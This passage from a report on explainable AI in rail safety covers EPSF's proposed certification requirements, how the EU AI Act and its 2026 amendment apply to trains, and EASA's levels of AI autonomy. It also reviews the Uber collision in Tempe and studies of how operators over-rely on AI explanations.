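If the group with real explanations found no more faults than the group with edge maps, the explanations would have added nothing. If it found more than the edge-map group but no more than the group that ran its own tests, developers could use explanations when convenient, but assessors would have no reason to require them. If it found more than both, an explanation that revealed no fault would for the first time have a measured value as evidence in a rail safety case. That value would apply only to faults like the planted ones, and it could be high for marker boards and close to zero for blurred faces.

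## Who needs an explanation and whether it helps them

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps the person who receives it do their job. Engineers looking for a planted fault have plenty of time and can test whatever an explanation suggests. But an assessor has to decide whether a train may enter service, a remote supervisor may have seconds to react to an alarm, and an accident investigator works backwards from a single event.

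### The French authority's four requirements

In October 2023, EPSF proposed four requirements for authorising trains or fixed installations that contain machine learning:

1. The applicant must be able to determine and demonstrate a level of accuracy for each output, within a stated scope of use.
2. Somebody must monitor the system in service to make sure that it stays that accurate.
3. After an incident or accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the system did.
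4. Staff must have the skills and tools to examine its outputs critically.

These are not binding rules. EPSF wrote that it had no expertise in machine learning and wanted to start an informed discussion between specialists in that field and rail safety specialists.

The first requirement matters most for certification, and applicants can meet it without providing an explanation. EPSF counts an output as accurate if it is correct and arrives in time, so a detector that reports "human" too late for the train to brake is inaccurate. When applicants describe the train as a whole, they may treat the learned component as a "black box" if they identify its inputs, its outputs and how the train uses them. They must also justify the network's design, training, validation and hardware. The assessor would therefore learn how the developers built the network and how often it is wrong, but not necessarily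 why it produced a particular output.

Explanations become necessary once the train is running. French rail operators report more than 20,000 safety events to EPSF each year. Operators, infrastructure managers, EPSF and the national accident investigation bureau analyse these events to find out which safety barriers failed and why. If a learned component was involved, they would first replay the event with the same frozen network and the recorded inputs. If the replay showed that the component had failed, they would need a local explanation of that one output. EPSF accepts that this may require special tools and knowledge.

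A replay depends on recording the right data. EPSF leaves open whether trains should store the raw sensor data, partly processed data or the network's final input. Suppose the software crops each image before the network receives it, and cuts off a person at the edge of the track. Replaying only the final input would show that the network correctly found nobody, but not that the cropping had removed the person. Raw data would reveal the mistake, but an uncompressed high-definition camera taking 25 images a second produces about 560 gigabytes an hour. Compression reduces this but can alter pixels, so the replay might give a different output.

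The railway would also have to keep every version of the neural network and hardware that can run it. Trains, metros and trams stay in service for more than 30 years, according to UNIFE (2025), the association of European rail suppliers.

For the fourth requirement, EPSF divides people into three groups by how much time they have. Specialists analysing an accident can take weeks and bring in outside experts. Immediately after the accident, somebody has to decide whether to suspect the learned component and whether to suspend every identical one. Replaying the recorded images through the network would probably help more with this decision than a heat map. If the network again outputs "no obstacle" for an image with a clearly visible person, the railway has enough reason to act before anyone knows the cause. Operators use the system while trains are running and have to judge its outputs quickly.

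EPSF wants these operators to be able to interpret each output and to be trained in how the model works and what its limits are. They should also have another way to confirm or reject the output, and regular reminders that the system can be wrong. EPSF's example is a system that detects cracks in rails and proposes maintenance. An explanation might show a technician that an alarm came from a patch of rust. But EPSF assumes that if the system misses a crack, the technician has no output to question. Protection against this more dangerous error therefore depends on the first requirement, demonstrated accuracy.

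A year later, twelve EPSF staff members, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, presented a revised version at a conference, titled *Machine learning algorithm in railway safety critical applications*. They kept the four requirements but were more definite about the evidence. They found it difficult to envisage a formal proof of accuracy and assumed that the safety demonstration would be partly statistical.

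The 2024 version also changed one of the open questions under the first requirement. In 2023, EPSF asked how developers could show that a model suits its function. The 2024 version adds that this means showing that "the output is based on the correct characteristics of the input". A person detector that relies on platform edges would fail this test even if its measured accuracy were excellent. The French authority was therefore interested in what a network's output is based on, both before approval and after an accident. It still posed this as a research question and hoped that work on explainable AI would help answer it.

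### What European law adds

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, has been in force since 1 August 2024, although many of its rules apply later. Its requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These systems must also be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their outputs. A manufacturer could try to meet this transparency requirement with clear instructions and a stated confidence level, without a heat map.

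These requirements do not apply directly to main-line trains, which fall under Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. AI safety components in products covered by Section A must meet the requirements directly. For products covered by Section B, the requirements are meant to be added to the sector's own rules.

The EU AI Act's *Article 106* (2024) links the Act to rail by amending the directive on rail interoperability. When the European Commission adopts technical specifications that concern AI safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". This duty falls on the Commission, so train manufacturers have nothing new to comply with until it writes the rules. The wording leaves the Commission some freedom, though ignoring the Act's requirements altogether would be hard to defend. For example, it could turn the general requirement for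 interpretable outputs into a rule that investigators must be able to replay every braking decision, which would suit a train with no staff on board.

The dates changed in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Article 106 and the matching articles for other sectors |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules for classifying AI in products as high-risk, and the requirements for products in Section A |
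| No date set in Article 106 | Rail specifications that take the requirements into account |

Machinery, by contrast, has a deadline of 2 August 2028. The amendment moved it from Section A to Section B but obliged the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules and have them apply by that date. A driverless yard tractor could therefore face specific European AI requirements before a driverless train does.

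UNIFE points out that the European rail specifications do not cover metros and trams, so urban rail does not benefit from the sector route. It asked the Commission to treat urban and other railways alike. A metro's AI is not high-risk merely because it is outside that route, since it must also fall under one of the Act's product laws or listed uses. But the same obstacle detector could face different legal requirements on a regional train and on a metro.

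The 2026 amendment also changed which systems count as safety components. The original definition covered a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Both criteria remain, but a component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, convenience, automation or quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

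For rail, the new definition would probably work out as follows.

| System | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector that applies the brakes | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent collisions. |
| Obstacle warning for a driver | Yes | Its purpose is the same, even though the driver decides. |
| Energy-saving speed advice | Probably not | A mistake wastes energy, provided that train protection still enforces the speed limit. |
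| Diagnosis of faulty track circuits | Probably not | A wrong diagnosis mainly causes delay. |
| Wheel inspection that decides which pictures engineers see | Probably yes | A missed defect could leave a damaged wheel in service. |

A network behind an independent checker is harder to classify. Its manufacturer could argue that the network's failure endangers nobody because the checker blocks unsafe outputs. An authority could reply that the network's purpose is to find free track and so prevent collisions. The manufacturer's argument would be much weaker if the checker looked only for rails, because such a checker might accept a path with a person standing on it.

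The amendment also lets member states permit tests of Section B products in real conditions, provided the developer and the responsible authority first agree on a test plan. These tests could help railways collect data on some of the encounters with obstacles that test datasets lack.

None of these changes gives passengers a right to an explanation. The AI Act gives this right to people affected by certain high-risk decisions, but only a few of the Act's articles apply to main-line trains, and this is not one of them.

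### How aviation divides its explanations

Aviation regulators distinguish more explicitly between recipients of explanations. In the March 2024 edition of its guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, put "development & post-ops" explainability under AI assurance, next to the evidence that developers have trained the model properly. It put "operational" explainability under human factors, next to teamwork between people and AI and the handling of errors.

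This matches the division in EPSF's note. The first kind serves engineers, assessors and investigators, who have time to study technical detail. The second serves pilots and controllers, who need a little information at the right moment. A manufacturer could provide one kind of explanation without the other.

How much explanation operators need also depends on how much they still decide. EASA (2026) described its current approach in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. It uses four levels of AI:

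- At Level 0, AI collects and analyses information without any direct contact with the user.
- At Level 1, it assists a person who makes the decisions.
- At Level 2, it makes some decisions itself under human oversight.
- At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

On this scale, a system that warns a train driver of obstacles would be at Level 1. A driverless GoA 4 train would be close to Level 3. Operational explanations matter most at Levels 1 and 2. At Level 3 there may be nobody to read them, leaving only the explanations meant for developers and investigators.

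EASA asks for a level of explanation that is "fit for the safety and operational context", but its conference paper sets no threshold. EASA warns that operators may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also asks applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Railways could ask the same about a remote supervisor who watches several trains.

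The newest version of the guidance was still a draft in September, after the consultation closed on 12 August. EASA (2026) announced in June that the draft adds Level 3 and covers operations in which the user is remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft, describes the same division between operational explanations and those for engineers, certifiers and investigators.

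Binding rules will take longer. EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. So far, the aviation sector has established who needs which explanation, but not what makes an explanation good enough.

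### What investigators learned from the Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Much of its account came from data the car had recorded.

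| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | The laser scanner detected her as an unknown, stationary object. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle. |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her. |
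| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path and recognised the danger. A one-second delay began. |
| 0.2 | The delay ended. The system sounded an alert and started to slow the car. |

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was roughly 110 metres away, travelling at about 71 km/h. A car braking firmly at that speed stops in about 30 metres, so the radar detected her early enough for the car to stop. The investigators found the causes in what the system did after detecting her.

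Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path. It treated her as a new object and often assumed she was standing still, although she was steadily crossing the road. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had also added the one-second delay to reduce false alarms, and it used up most of the time that remained. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving and relied on a safety operator to step in, but the operator had been looking at a phone.

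A heat map would have added little to this account. It might have suggested why the classification kept changing, for example because the classifier responded first to the bicycle's frame and then to Herzberg's outline, and Uber's engineers could have used that to improve the classifier. But the changes did so much harm because the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever the classification changed, and an engineer could read that rule without a heat map. The label "bicycle" was also reasonable for a person pushing one, so even a perfect explanation of it would have revealed nothing wrong.

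Replaying the event was more informative. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a revised version of its software, which detected Herzberg at 88 metres and would have started braking about four seconds before the impact. This is good evidence that the revisions would have mattered in this collision, though it is Uber's own simulation and covers only one case.

The records were so useful partly because Uber's system worked in stages. One part classified objects, another predicted their paths and a third planned the car's movements. Each produced outputs that an investigator could understand. If a single network had turned sensor data directly into steering and braking commands, the records would have contained no classifications or predicted paths, and investigators would have depended much more on post-hoc explanations. A railway can make its trains easier to investigate by requiring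 separate stages and recording the output of each.

In the Tempe accident, the sensors did detect the victim. If a train's camera network misses a person, the record will show only "no obstacle" in image after image. Investigators would know which component failed, but they would have to examine the network to find out why. EPSF's demand for local explanations matters most in this situation. The most suitable explanations are probably counterfactuals, such as edited copies of the recorded images with the person in lighter clothing or further from a mast.

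### What people do with explanations

An explanation should help an operator accept more of the system's correct outputs and reject more of its wrong ones, but it may instead make every output more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people worked with an AI on product reviews and law-school admission questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not these were correct.

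This effect can be hard to notice, because it may improve the operator's overall results. Suppose a system that recognises trackside signals gives 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Without explanations, a supervisor accepts 90% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, the supervisor accepts 96% of the right outputs and 70% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
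|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 855 | 912 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 25 | 15 |
| Correct decisions in total | 880 | 927 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 25 | 35 |

In this invented example, the supervisor makes 47 more correct decisions but lets through 40% more wrong outputs. A study of operators therefore has to report results for correct and wrong outputs separately.

A medical experiment made this separation with heat maps. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. They saw some predictions from a sound AI model and others from a deliberately biased one, for example one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. The biased model's heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray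 unrelated to the disease. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| Help from AI | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sound model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Sound model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by eleven percentage points. The heat maps should have exposed the bias, but they recovered only about two of those points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the clinicians were experts in reading the images and the maps highlighted the wrong places, this is strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard. A rail supervisor might do somewhat better, since a person on a track is easier to recognise than pneumonia, but would have much less time.

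More readable models do not necessarily solve the problem either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants could see how the model calculated each price, and others saw only the result. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to process. Rudin's case for readable models therefore holds better for an assessor, who can study every branch in advance, than for an operator who must catch a mistake while working.

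*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of people who used heat maps to work with image classifiers. The maps sometimes improved performance, but studies often found no effect, and some found harm. The maps helped mostly when the AI was wrong if the task was to judge the AI, such as by predicting its mistakes, and mostly when the AI was right if the task was to judge the image itself.

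In rail, explanations may help engineers and investigators when the AI has made a mistake, because their task is to judge the AI. Explanations would help a remote supervisor least when the network is wrong, because the supervisor has to judge the image itself to decide whether somebody is on the track.

Even people whose job is to judge the AI do not always benefit from explanations. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues showed 54 people the outputs and heat maps of image classifiers, some of which were defective, and asked whether each classifier was ready for sale. The participants relied mainly on whether the outputs were correct, and failed to identify the defective classifiers from the maps. The sample is small, but the task is close to an assessor's. The result supports TÜV Rheinland's doubts about the heat maps in safe.trAIn.

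Adding a person does not guarantee a better result than the AI achieves alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI explained its outputs made no significant difference. Most of these experiments did not involve trained staff protecting a safety-critical system, so the size of the effect may not carry over to railways. Its direction is still a reason not to count an operator who is shown an explanation, such as a heat map, as an independent safety barrier.

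Müller and Klausing's experiment with pictures of railway trespassers is closer to a remote supervisor's task, although still pictures lack much of the pressure of a real alarm.

### Explanations that operators can check

Explanations can reduce misplaced trust if they make the answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations made little difference when checking them took as much effort as solving the maze.

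A heat map is hard to check in this sense. A supervisor can see that the hot area covers a bush, but cannot tell whether the network has mistaken the bush for a person or detected a person behind it. An enlarged picture of that area and a distance measured by a separate laser scanner would help the supervisor decide what is on the track. They would explain nothing about the network, but they would provide what EPSF asks for, an independent means of confirming or rejecting an output.

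Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested 199 people who used an AI to help choose healthier ingredients for meals. Making them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, or wait for it, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did, but the participants disliked the designs that worked best.

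A railway could use this method in maintenance, where a technician can record an opinion about a wheel before seeing the system's result. The method would be much harder to use on a moving train. At 160 km/h, a train travels 222 metres in the five seconds a supervisor might spend forming an independent opinion. The train should therefore start braking as soon as it detects an obstacle, and the supervisor should decide only whether it may continue. The supervisor would then have time to check the evidence, and a false alarm would cause a delay. Automatic braking would not help with obstacles that the detector misses.
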